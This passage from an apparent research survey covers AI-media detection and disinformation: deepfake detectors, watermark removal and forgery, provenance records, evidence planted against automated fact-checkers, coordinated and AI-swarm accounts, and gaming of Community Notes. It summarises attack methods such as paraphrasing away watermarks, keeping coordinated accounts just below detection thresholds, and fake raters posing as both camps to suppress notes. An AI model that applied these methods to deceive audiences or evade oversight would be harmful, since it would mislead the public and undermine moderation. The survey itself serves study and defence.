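The gap between laboratory and real-world results is larger for detectors of images, audio and video. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap using material people encountered in 2024. Social media users had flagged it as possibly fake, or journalists and others had uploaded it to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Analysts traced items to their original sources where they could, looked for signs of AI, and excluded items they couldn't determine to be real or fake.

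Nine open-source detectors, three for each medium, had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00 on the test data from their original publications. On the new collection of items submitted by the public, they scored between 0.43 and 0.63, so most were close to guessing. The best commercial detectors classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio correctly. The audio figure is probably too high, because analysts who couldn't trace a clip labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors had also done so. But people mostly submit items that they can't judge themselves, which makes the collection harder than a random sample of uploads.

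Unfamiliar material seems to explain much of this failure. When the researchers retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection, the best video detector got 75% of the remaining items right and the best audio detector 86%, close to the commercial products. Background music falls somewhere between unfamiliar material and an attack, because forgers often add it whether or not they are trying to evade detectors. It lowered the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by about 18%.

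### New generators and deliberate attacks

Detectors have performed near chance on videos from newer generators. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a test of seven detectors on fake crisis footage from nine sources. Their average AUROC was 0.51 to 0.57 for open-source generators and 0.44 to 0.54 for commercial ones. With the threshold set to flag 5% of real videos, they caught 3% to 7.5% of the fakes, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught. Results depend on the detectors and videos used, though. In *RobustSora* (2025), which includes videos from OpenAI's Sora 2, ten models had accuracies from 52% to 82%.

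Image detectors do better on new generators on average, but perform badly on a few. The detector in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on 33 generators that were absent from its training data, but only 0.54 on one of them. On Adobe's Firefly its AUROC was 0.90, yet it classified just 59% of the images correctly. It still scored most fakes above most real pictures, but the scores had shifted, so the fixed threshold no longer separated the two well. A developer with some labelled Firefly images could move the threshold, but that would not help with the generator where the AUROC was 0.54, because the detector's ranking there was barely better than chance.

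Fake videos are much easier to detect when the detector knows who is supposed to be on screen. *ExposeAnyone* (2026) describes a detector that learns how a particular person's face moves during speech. It reached an average AUROC of 0.94 on Sora 2 videos of three people, while earlier detectors failed on the same videos. The method needs genuine footage of the person, so it suits politicians better than private citizens like the former pupil in the Talarico case.

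None of these failures required an attacker. New generators mostly push the AUROC towards 0.5, but an attacker who targets the detector can push it close to zero, as Eddoubi and colleagues did with their pixel changes. Simple changes to picture quality also defeated most open-source detectors in a benchmark cited by *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that the generator adds to its output, so that a detector can check for the signal instead of guessing from style. In one well-known scheme for text, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, changing the division after every word, and the model chooses green words more often than it otherwise would. If half the vocabulary is green each time, 200 words of ordinary prose will contain about 100 green words, give or take 7. A text of that length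 with 140 green words almost certainly carries the watermark. Watermarking also increases the total variation distance between AI and human text, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ, and so raises the limit on how well any detector can perform. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-made content in a similar way, but a forger can still use a generator that adds no watermark.

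Removal means destroying the watermark in AI-made material so that it passes as unmarked. Sadasivan and colleagues did this by having a language model paraphrase watermarked passages several times. At a false positive rate of 1%, the paraphrasing cut the share that the detector caught from 99.3% to 9.7%, usually with only a slight loss in the text's quality. For images, *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) reports that adding a second watermark can erase the first.

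Forgery means putting a valid mark on something that the generator didn't make. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a model a million times and learned enough of its secret watermarking rule to help people write "marked" sentences by hand. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013. To forge an image watermark, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) needed only one marked picture and no knowledge of the scheme, in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*.

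Attackers can remove a watermark to hide evidence that content is AI-made, or forge one to create false evidence. If someone adds an AI company's watermark to a genuine photograph of police violence, the police can cite a technical test to claim that the picture is artificial. *Reject and Report* (2026) warns of this use and reports that one watermarking scheme accepted up to 46% of a certain kind of forgery. The forgeries it rejected looked like ordinary unmarked pictures, so the company would not learn that its watermark was under attack.

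Making a mark harder to remove can make it easier to forge. Some detectors search a database of everything a model has written and accept loose matches so that they can still catch paraphrased text. Sadasivan and colleagues showed how an attacker could use this to frame a student who wrote their own essay. The attacker asks the model to paraphrase the essay, the database stores the paraphrase, and the detector then flags the original as a match. This worked every time in their test.

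### Provenance records

A provenance record is signed metadata that accompanies a file and describes the file's origin. The main standard is C2PA, whose records are called Content Credentials. The camera or editing program writes a statement of how it made or changed the file, binds the statement to the file's contents, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check whether the statement has changed since it was signed.

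The signature authenticates the provenance record, but *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) states that valid provenance data "is not proof that the content is true", and that its value depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that C2PA protects only part of a file, because the check skips any portion that the record lists as excluded.

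A provenance record is easy to remove, because a screenshot doesn't carry it. Platforms also remove records without meaning to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "most upload paths" strip them, and *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) says that they may not survive when a platform re-encodes a file. Both statements are general descriptions and don't come with counts from a test of named platforms. They also don't establish whether viewers see a label when a record survives, since a platform can keep the metadata and display nothing. A proper test would upload the same signed files to every platform, check whether the copies keep the record, and note what each viewer sees.

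*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that if a platform treated a missing record as suspicious, honest content would need records too. Until nearly all cameras and programs add them, such a rule would cast doubt on most genuine pictures.

Forging the signature on a record is very hard without the secret key, but attackers often don't need to forge it. They could display a fake image on a screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its photographs, which would give the new photograph a valid record. To discredit a genuine photograph, they could strip its record, make a trivial change in an AI editor that signs its output, and circulate the copy. The new record would accurately show that AI was used, and many viewers would conclude that the scene was invented.

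Watermarks and signed records can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A watermark holds little information but may survive a screenshot, so it can point to a full signed record that the publisher stores elsewhere. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends this combination and notes that a conflict between the watermark and the signed record gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate.

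### What a result can be used for

Detectors are good enough for deciding what a person should examine first. In tests by Chandra and colleagues, 99% of the images flagged by the best commercial detector were fake, but the detector missed 29% of the fakes. A newsroom could reasonably check the flagged images first, but it couldn't assume the others were genuine. The 99% figure would also be lower on a platform where fakes are rare, as the previous section explained. Text detectors are better suited to judging an account with many posts than a single short text.

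A detector score alone cannot prove that an item is artificial or real. Honest editing or a forged watermark may produce a high score, and a humanizer or a new generator may produce a low one. For suspected cheating, Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation. A valid provenance record is stronger evidence than a score because it identifies a signer who can answer for it, but a missing record proves nothing. In the Talarico case, the detector was right, but the former pupil's denial was better evidence.

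## How do false stories and coordinated accounts get past platform filters?

An honest story may contain AI-generated material and a false one may contain none, so platforms can't find falsehoods just by detecting AI. Their filters can also use signals such as the text of a story, the age and followers of the account that posted it, and whether the accounts sharing it behave like independent people. Attackers can fake all of these signals, some more easily than others.

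### Respectable wording

Detectors of false news often rely on style, because most of the real articles they train on come from sober outlets and many of the fake ones come from sensational sites. To measure how much this matters, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid, then ran 13 detectors on the results. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of each class it finds with the share of its labels that are right (100 is perfect).

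All 13 got worse. Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, dropped the most, from 71 to 33 on one collection. Guessing would score about 50, so the model was largely following the style.

SheepDog, the remedy Wu and colleagues propose, trains a detector on three versions of each article: the original, a rewrite in a sober tone and a rewrite in a sensational tone. Training penalises the detector for giving the three versions different verdicts. A larger model also supplies reasons for calling an article fake, such as a lack of credible sources, and the detector learns to predict them. The table compares SheepDog with an ordinarily trained version of RoBERTa, the language model it builds on.

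| Collection | RoBERTa, original articles | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, original articles | SheepDog, restyled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolitiFact (politics) | 87 | 76 | 88 | 81 |
| GossipCop (celebrities) | 74 | 71 | 76 | 74 |
| LUN (satire, hoaxes and propaganda) | 82 | 52 | 93 | 86 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the rewritten articles. Without them, SheepDog's score on the restyled LUN articles dropped from 86 to 53, while removing the reasons lowered it only to 85. The test is harsher than a real attack in one respect, because it also rewrites true stories in a tabloid style, and someone who spreads false stories can't change how outlets like CNN write.

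Newer models have the same weakness. *MANTIS* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash classified 81% of PolitiFact articles correctly in their original form and 66% after a change of style. Its accuracy fell to 63% when the articles were made more or less emotional, and to 62% when they were changed to invite sharing more or less strongly. The test used only 90 articles. The model also had to answer in one word without searching the web, so the results probably understate how well a careful user could do with it. SheepDog's accuracy fell from 88% to 77% when the invitation to share changed, a kind of rewriting it hadn't trained on. The detector proposed in *MANTIS* trains on whichever of six rewrites fools it most, and its accuracy stayed at 90% or above on all three kinds of change.

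In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) found that detectors tend to treat neutral articles as real and emotional ones as fake. Their defence rewrites every incoming article in a neutral tone before judging it. This works fairly well, but in a test on Chinese articles it used 14 hours of processor time, compared with 10 minutes for the detector from *MANTIS*.

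Even a detector that ignored style completely could miss a false report that differs from a true one by a single name or date, because nothing in the wording shows which is right. *Attacks by Content* (2025) makes this point and recommends checking claims against outside evidence.

### Planted evidence

An automated fact-checker searches for documents about a claim, reads them and gives a verdict, usually with an explanation. It can catch a well-written lie, but an attacker can plant documents for it to find.

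*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on two fact-checking systems, DEFAME and InFact, which break a claim into smaller questions and look for evidence on each. The researchers used only claims that a system had judged correctly before the attack. Each claim had about 820 genuine pieces of evidence, and adding about eight planted passages, or 1%, reversed 42% of DEFAME's verdicts and 46% of InFact's. The share was so high partly because the systems read only the passages that best match their search queries, and the researchers wrote theirs to match. Planted passages made up 65% of what DEFAME retrieved.

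The fact-checkers' published explanations also helped the attackers. For example, when one system rejected the claim that a New Zealand food bill banned gardening, its explanation was that the bill let people grow food for their own use. An attacker who reads this knows which point to contradict, and can plant a passage claiming that home growers must follow strict registration rules. When the researchers stopped using the explanations to decide which questions to target, their success rate against InFact fell from 46% to 34%. Withholding explanations would make the attack harder, but it would leave readers unable to check the verdict.

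Larger models can also be misled by false documents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, gave GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash three documents on each of 638 claims and asked for one of six verdicts, from "true" to "false" or "uncertain". They then replaced one, two or all three documents with false ones. On average, the most damaging replacements were real articles with a decisive detail changed, such as a date or a dose. With these, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 53% to 39% when one document was replaced, 30% when two were, and 9% when all three were.

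More elaborate procedures often did worse. A method that builds the best case for and against a claim before deciding got 52% right with GPT-5.4 on clean evidence, but only 9% after one of the three documents was altered. Another method, which assesses the evidence in stages, resisted documents containing hidden instructions. One such document lowered its accuracy with GPT-5.4 only from 54% to 53%, but one altered article lowered it to 33%. A defence against prompt injection may therefore give little protection against documents that simply make false claims.

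Researchers disagree about how realistic it is for attackers to plant evidence. Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DECEIVE-AFC*, argue that attackers can seldom control what a fact-checker finds on the open web, and that rewording the claim is more practical. They used indirect names, irrelevant facts and double negatives to make claims harder to search for and reason about without changing their meaning. The accuracy of a fact-checker that could search the web fell from 79% to 54%. The opposing case comes from He and colleagues, who note that a standard collection of web evidence draws on almost 400,000 sources, including sites where anyone can post. But they inserted their planted passages directly into the collection, so they didn't test whether a search engine would have found them.

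Whether a few new pages can dominate search results probably depends on the claim. Thousands of pages already discuss whether vaccines cause autism, so eight more would be unlikely to rank high among them. In a data void like the one around the Talarico accusation, eight pages might be most of what exists. *Attacks by Content* recommends reusing earlier fact-checks because misleading claims often recur, but this doesn't help with a newly invented story.

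Filters for planted evidence, like other defences tested only on old attacks, can miss new ones. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) tested a filter whose makers had reported that it detected 94% of planted passages. It caught 27% to 38% of the passages they had a language model write to read naturally. Their replacement, which looks for passages that fit poorly with the other evidence on the same claim, caught 70% to 86%. However, they tested it on attacks that weren't designed to evade it, and it assumes that genuine evidence outnumbers planted evidence, which may not be true in a data void.

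### Accounts that act alike

Information about a single account is weak evidence of manipulation. Filters have long used follower counts, posting rates and profile details to find bots, but *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) describes simple rules based on these as unreliable now that bots can write naturally and build social networks. An operator can also let an account age before using it, as the Talarico operators reportedly did.

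Investigators look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains the usual assumption that genuine users show some individuality. An investigator lists what each account did in a given period (the links it shared, the phrases it used, the posts it repeated) and connects accounts whose lists overlap. If two accounts each shared 20 links in a month and 15 were the same, they shared 25 different links between them, so their overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. Two strangers who also shared 20 links each, but had only one in common, would score 1/39, or about 0.03. Some methods also give more weight to rare items, since millions of people may share a football result but few share an obscure blog. A human investigator then examines clusters of strongly connected accounts.

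The threshold for connecting two accounts has to be high because a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. Even if two unrelated accounts had only a one-in-a-billion chance of crossing the threshold, the method would connect about 500 innocent pairs. An operator can exploit this by keeping each pair of its accounts just below the threshold.

AI makes it much easier to disguise coordinated text posts. If 500 accounts post the same sentence, a search for duplicates finds them immediately. A language model can write 500 versions, some angry and some joking, with no distinctive phrase in common. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that most detection methods rely on identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or close timing, and describes these signals as easy to avoid with language models. It also cites an experiment in which bot detectors trained on older data lost accuracy on a simulated network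 of accounts run by a language model.

Detectors can compare meaning instead of wording. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes systems that combine the timing of posts with a language model's representation of their content, so that two differently worded versions of one message can still match. But posts from people who agree with each other will match too. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that viral trends and memes also make unconnected people act alike.

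Even after operators reword the posts, the accounts may still log in from the same network, use the same devices or pay with the same card. Platforms can see these links, but outside researchers usually can't. Operators can hide them with some effort and expense, and they can spread their posts over several days, but pushing a topic into the trending list takes many posts at about the same time. If they want to promote one website, the accounts have to mention it. Operators therefore can't easily remove all similarity without making the campaign less effective.

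### AI swarms

Operators of fake accounts have so far had to direct them by hand or with simple scripts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) argues that AI agents could take over this work. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

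They say some parts of this have already happened. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and language models have changed people's firmly held beliefs in laboratory studies. Other researchers have documented networks of accounts that post text generated by language models. In separate research on multi-agent systems, AI agents have made plans, stored memories and communicated with each other.

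The rest is a forecast by Schroeder and colleagues. They expect that one operator could run thousands of personas, that these personas could join communities and slowly shift members' views, and that a swarm might run millions of small experiments to learn which messages work. They also expect varied slang, photographs and posting rhythms to defeat detectors that look for accounts acting in sync. If platforms improve their detectors, attackers could train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of a genuine grassroots movement. The article gives no example of an operation with all five features, and it says the harms to democracy depend on how platforms and governments respond.

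The forecast is plausible because most of the components exist, but it is less clear whether they would work well together for months without supervision. A persona that runs for longer can win more trust, but it also has more chances to contradict itself or reveal that it shares a server with other accounts. Schroeder and colleagues see detection as a way to make attacks more expensive and more likely to be discovered, and don't expect it to stop every swarm.

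### Real people, AI-written posts

Checking that each account belongs to a real person would exclude swarms but not "cyborg propaganda", a term used in *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026). A campaign sends its supporters an instruction through an app. A language model turns it into a different post for each supporter, in a style that fits their background and earlier posts, and the supporters publish these on their own accounts. Everyone who posts is real, no two posts are the same, and the message spreads through genuine friendships, so all three signals look normal.

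Parts of this system have been in use for years. Act.IL, an app active until 2022, organised volunteers to amplify political messages. According to an investigation that Kunst and colleagues cite, a product called LogiVote now generates a unique comment for each user to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Their evidence for the abilities of several commercial tools is weaker because it comes from the sellers' advertising, which they acknowledge shows what the companies say they can do rather than what customers have done.

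It is hard to say when such a campaign becomes manipulation. Suppose a union asks 5,000 members to post about a tax bill and offers AI-written drafts to those who find writing difficult, while a lobbying firm pays 5,000 users to do the same and hides its client. The two campaigns' posts, accounts and timing could look identical to a platform. Defenders can fairly say that these tools let ordinary people compete with advertisers and influencers, and that supporters may hold the views they post. Critics reply that readers think they are seeing thousands of independent judgments when a single organiser chose the message.

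Kunst and colleagues argue that the deception lies in hiding the organiser, not in using AI. They would accept the case for these tools if poorly funded groups had similar access to them, participants could see who was behind an instruction, users could substantially change the drafts, and the organiser were accountable. They conclude that the commercial systems meet none of these conditions. They base this conclusion on how the systems work and are sold, not on a study of users, some of whom may edit their drafts heavily.

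In 2018 Meta defined coordinated inauthentic behaviour as groups working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Research cited by Kunst and colleagues found that Meta later narrowed its focus to "adversarial threat actors". A domestic campaign whose supporters post under their own names could fall outside Meta's definition, even if nobody knows who wrote the posts.

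### False reports

Coordinated accounts can also attack through a platform's complaint system. Platforms ask users to report abuse, and a large number of reports can get a post removed or moved up the queue for review. An attacker who wants to silence someone can have many accounts falsely report that person, hoping the platform will remove legitimate posts (a false positive).

In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members filed false complaints against activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government to get them taken off Facebook. Some members also ran accounts that impersonated their targets, then reported the genuine accounts as fake.

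Speakers with small audiences are the easiest to silence with false reports. If a platform hid any post that received 50 reports, an attacker with 50 accounts could hide anything. Requiring reports from a certain share of viewers would protect a celebrity with a million viewers, but not an activist with 500. The platform could instead give less weight to reports from people whose earlier reports were wrong, but an attacker can earn a good record by reporting real spam first. Better detection of coordinated accounts would also help, though real people who dislike the same speaker may report them together too. Schroeder and colleagues warn that false reports could corrupt some of the defences they propose against swarms. The next section examines a related risk to Community Notes, which lets users rate one another's fact-checks.

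### What investigators find and miss

Investigators still find influence operations, including ones that use AI. OpenAI caught the Iranian scheme to invent reporters, and researchers attributed the Talarico videos to Storm-1516. AI companies have evidence that platforms lack, because they can see what an operator asks a model to write. They can't see these requests if the operator runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

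Researchers find some coordinated accounts because the operators make mistakes. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it declined a request, and identified 1,140 accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. The search would have missed accounts whose operators deleted those replies before posting.

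Investigators therefore can't infer much about how many operations they miss from how many they find. A rise in takedowns could mean more operations, better detection or more careless operators. Ecologists estimate the size of wild animal populations by comparing two independent searches, and the same method might seem to help here. Suppose a platform finds 40 operations, outside researchers find 30, and 20 are on both lists. The researchers found half of the platform's 40, which suggests that they find about half of all operations and that there are about 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so both searches would have missed about 10.

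The estimate assumes that every operation is equally easy to find. If there were another 100 operations that neither search could detect, the lists and their overlap would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be at least 160. Platforms could instead run their own test operations and count how many their filters catch, but the result would apply only to operations that resemble the tests.

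## Can a coordinated group capture crowd-sourced fact-checking?

Platforms often can't tell an organised group from independent users who agree, but they can try to reduce the influence a group gains from its size. X attempts this in Community Notes, where volunteers write short corrections to posts, called notes, and rate one another's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The programme began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar programmes, and Meta dropped its professional fact-checkers in the United States.

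People who post falsehoods have good reason to attack Community Notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note appeared.

### How X scores a note

Raters mark each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An algorithm then finds the numbers that make this formula fit all the ratings as closely as possible:

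predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm gives two raters similar viewpoint scores if they tend to like the same notes. It has no information about anyone's politics, but the resulting scale usually runs from political left to right.

The last term removes partisan approval. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product is positive and the formula already predicts a high rating, so a high rating raises the note's helpfulness score only slightly. Approval from the other side, where the product is negative, raises the score much more. Under the basic rule, X shows a note if its helpfulness score is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

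Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1, everyone's leniency is zero, and the overall mean is 0.2. Two notes each get 80 "helpful" and 20 "not helpful" ratings:

| Note | Approval in the +1 camp | Approval in the −1 camp | Helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Shown? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partisan | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
| Cross-party | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 0.6 | 0 | Yes |

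For the partisan note, the formula has to give 1 in the first camp (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5) and 0 in the second (0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5). Another 8,000 approving ratings from the first camp would leave the note's helpfulness at 0.3.

The real algorithm estimates the numbers for raters and notes at the same time. It also penalises estimates for being far from zero, so a note with only a few ratings rarely gets a high score. This penalty is five times as strong for helpfulness as for viewpoint, so the algorithm tends to attribute approval to viewpoint rather than helpfulness.

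### Posing as both camps

An account's viewpoint depends entirely on its past ratings of notes. Someone with several accounts can therefore have some rate like conservatives and others like progressives, then use them all against the same note.

Suppose ten people from each camp rate a note, and nine in each camp find it helpful. The note's score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If ten hostile accounts from one camp then mark it "not helpful", approval in that camp falls to 9 out of 20, but the score only drops to about 0.48 because the formula attributes part of the change to viewpoint. X still shows the note. If the ten accounts instead split up, with five posing as members of each camp, approval falls to 9 out of 15 in both. The score drops to 0.4, which is no longer above the threshold, so X stops showing the note. A group that stayed in one camp would need 20 accounts to lower the score that far.

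The same trick can promote a bad note. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford researchers and X's Community Notes team, simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes. The algorithm assigned these accounts viewpoints from about −0.4 to 0.4, a range that covers much of the real population. Of the recent notes below the threshold, 27% needed fewer than ten extra ratings from accounts in that range to rise above it. For notes with below-median scores, the share was 7%, or 10.7% if the accounts could reach more extreme viewpoints. None of the notes that the algorithm scored as clearly unhelpful were this easy to promote.

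Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs about $30, nearly all of it for phone plans, because every account needs a verified number. They say the method can also be reversed to remove notes already on display. These estimates cover only the formula, not X's other safeguards, and assume that no genuine users add ratings in response.

### Simulated suppression

How many hostile raters would it take to suppress one side's corrections across the whole system? Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on more than 15,000 simulated datasets. The main ones had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed as in X's real data. Each simulated note had a true helpfulness and viewpoint, so the researchers could check the algorithm's decisions against the right answers. They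 focused on two kinds of error:

- The suppression rate is the share of truly helpful notes that the algorithm doesn't publish.
- The pollution rate is the share of published notes that aren't truly helpful.

When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the suppression rate was 1.3% and the pollution rate was 7%. Real raters see only a small fraction of notes. With realistic numbers of ratings, both rates rose to 30–40%, even though all the raters were still honest. The suppression rate passed 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others.

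Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who rated unhelpful notes honestly but tended to mark helpful ones down. When these raters acted independently and consistently, both error rates reached 100% once they made up about 12% of all raters. X's code has a filter that removes raters who disagree too often with the final decisions. It worked while bad raters were rare, but above about 12% they changed the final decisions, so the filter no longer identified them as unreliable.

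Coordinated raters marked down only helpful notes with a chosen viewpoint, such as corrections to one party's posts. When they made up about 5% of all raters, they began to suppress more of the targeted notes than of the others. At about 20%, they suppressed all the helpful notes they targeted, and the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from around 20% to around 1%. Notes on the other side were largely unaffected. Suppressing nine in ten of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of all raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they preferred notes from one side.

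The simulation assumes that people rate according to X's formula plus random noise, that a single number captures a person's viewpoint, and that bad raters can tell which notes are helpful. The pollution rate can also overstate the harm, because a published note counts as pollution even if its true score is just below the threshold. Without bad raters, published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have appeared. When 25% of raters were coordinated, the targeted notes that still got through were 55% less helpful.

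The simulation's dataset had about 1.15 million real raters, so 5% to 20% would be roughly 58,000 to 230,000 accounts. But the simulated bad raters were spread at random across the notes, while a real group can direct all its accounts to the few notes it cares about. The percentages are therefore a reasonable guide to capturing the whole system, but not to suppressing a particular note.

Real ratings also suggest that many decisions are close. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, reran X's code without the ten most active raters, out of about 1.3 million. Of the 152,565 notes on display, 4,587 (3%) were no longer shown. Nothing suggests that these ten raters worked together, although the most active raters were also the most politically polarised. The test probably exaggerates the effect, because it let old notes change status,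 whereas X fixes a note's status after two weeks.

### X's safeguards

X has several checks besides the formula. It looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways and can discard their ratings. It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, although a group can supply these by having some of its accounts pose as one side and some as the other.

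X added another check because of work by Selvam and colleagues. It now calculates a separate score from raters it asked to rate the note, and withholds the note if this score differs too much from the overall one. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate, so if X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts.

Most of these checks protect against coordinated accounts promoting a bad note but do little to stop them from suppressing a good one. The recalculated scores and the four-rating minimum can only keep a note off the site. Only discarding suspicious ratings could restore a good note that coordinated accounts had voted down. The two-week lock protects older notes, but most people who see a post see it within about three days.

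Selvam and colleagues' paper is the closest thing to a reply from X. It cites the simulations by Truong and colleagues as complementary work and doesn't dispute them. X has also changed its scoring since those simulations. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that in late 2025 X introduced a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. This helps good notes appear but may also make manipulation easier, since Selvam and colleagues found that notes with more ratings were generally harder to manipulate.

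Outside researchers have proposed other defences. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) would give more influence to raters with a better record. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in published notes on one side, but warn that the algorithm's estimates of a note's side can be inaccurate.

### Evidence from real campaigns

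Elon Musk, X's owner, said in February 2025 that Community Notes were "being gamed", according to Indicator (2025), a publication that covers online deception. The best-documented case is from the 2024 UK election. Indicator's *Inside a pro Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together to protect 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others connected to the Conservative Party. The accounts marked down 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets and posted their own notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. An unusually high share of the notes on these tweets lost their "helpful" status.

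Five accounts are far fewer than 5% of raters, which fits the idea that a small share of raters can sway the outcome if they concentrate on a few notes. But Indicator couldn't establish who ran the accounts. Some of the accounts' objections were reasonable, so honest raters may have removed some of the notes anyway.

Another group organised openly. In March 2025, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked them to rate down a note on one of its X posts that made a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. X had been displaying the note, but stopped about 24 hours later. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports this case and at least twenty similar requests from that channel and another. The timing suggests the request may have worked, but a note can also lose its status through ordinary ratings, because more people rate it once X displays it.

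A note can fail to appear even when no one is attacking the system. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, Renée DiResta recounts that after the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that a conservative candidate had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. One post got 4.6 million views. Dozens of people wrote notes correcting the claim, but none of the notes reached the required agreement. If one camp sincerely believes a falsehood, its members can block the correction without coordinating. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined 1.9 million notes and ideological data from 13 countries, and concluded that this problem results from the system's design.

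Before the 2026 midterms, NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false election claims it examined on X, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Coordinated ratings may have kept some notes from appearing, but ordinary disagreement and a shortage of ratings could produce the same figure.

On the public evidence, small groups have probably suppressed individual notes, but nobody has shown that a group captured the system as a whole.

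### AI-written notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, though human raters still decide which ones appear. By September 2026, the number of notes displayed each day, from human and AI writers combined, had grown by 86%. X's own AI writer is by far the largest. Miller and colleagues, who work on it, report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones.

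AI-written notes seem good by the programme's own standard. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared 1,614 notes from an independent AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, and raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes. These ratings measure how helpful people find the notes, which isn't quite the same as how accurate they are.

Someone could try to flood the programme with misleading AI notes, but X limits this by requiring each new AI writer to pass automated checks on 50 trial notes, then setting its daily quota according to how raters judge its work. Power is more concentrated inside the company. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, points out that X itself runs the six AI accounts that dominate note writing. X has published its writer's code and holds the writer to the same quotas as any other, but one company's models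 now strongly influence which falsehoods get a proposed correction at all.

AI writers don't stop coordinated raters from voting a note down, and they may give those raters new ways to interfere. X's writer learns from past ratings, so a group that skews the ratings could also skew the notes it proposes later. The writer also deletes its notes when early ratings suggest they will fail, to save volunteers' time. It usually waits for five ratings, but can act on three or four if its prediction is confident enough. A few coordinated accounts that rated early might therefore get a good note withdrawn before most raters saw it. Miller and colleagues measured how well the deletion model predicts a note's outcome under ordinary ratings, but didn't report a test against raters trying to trigger deletions.

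## How do fake accounts and fake engagement steer recommendations?

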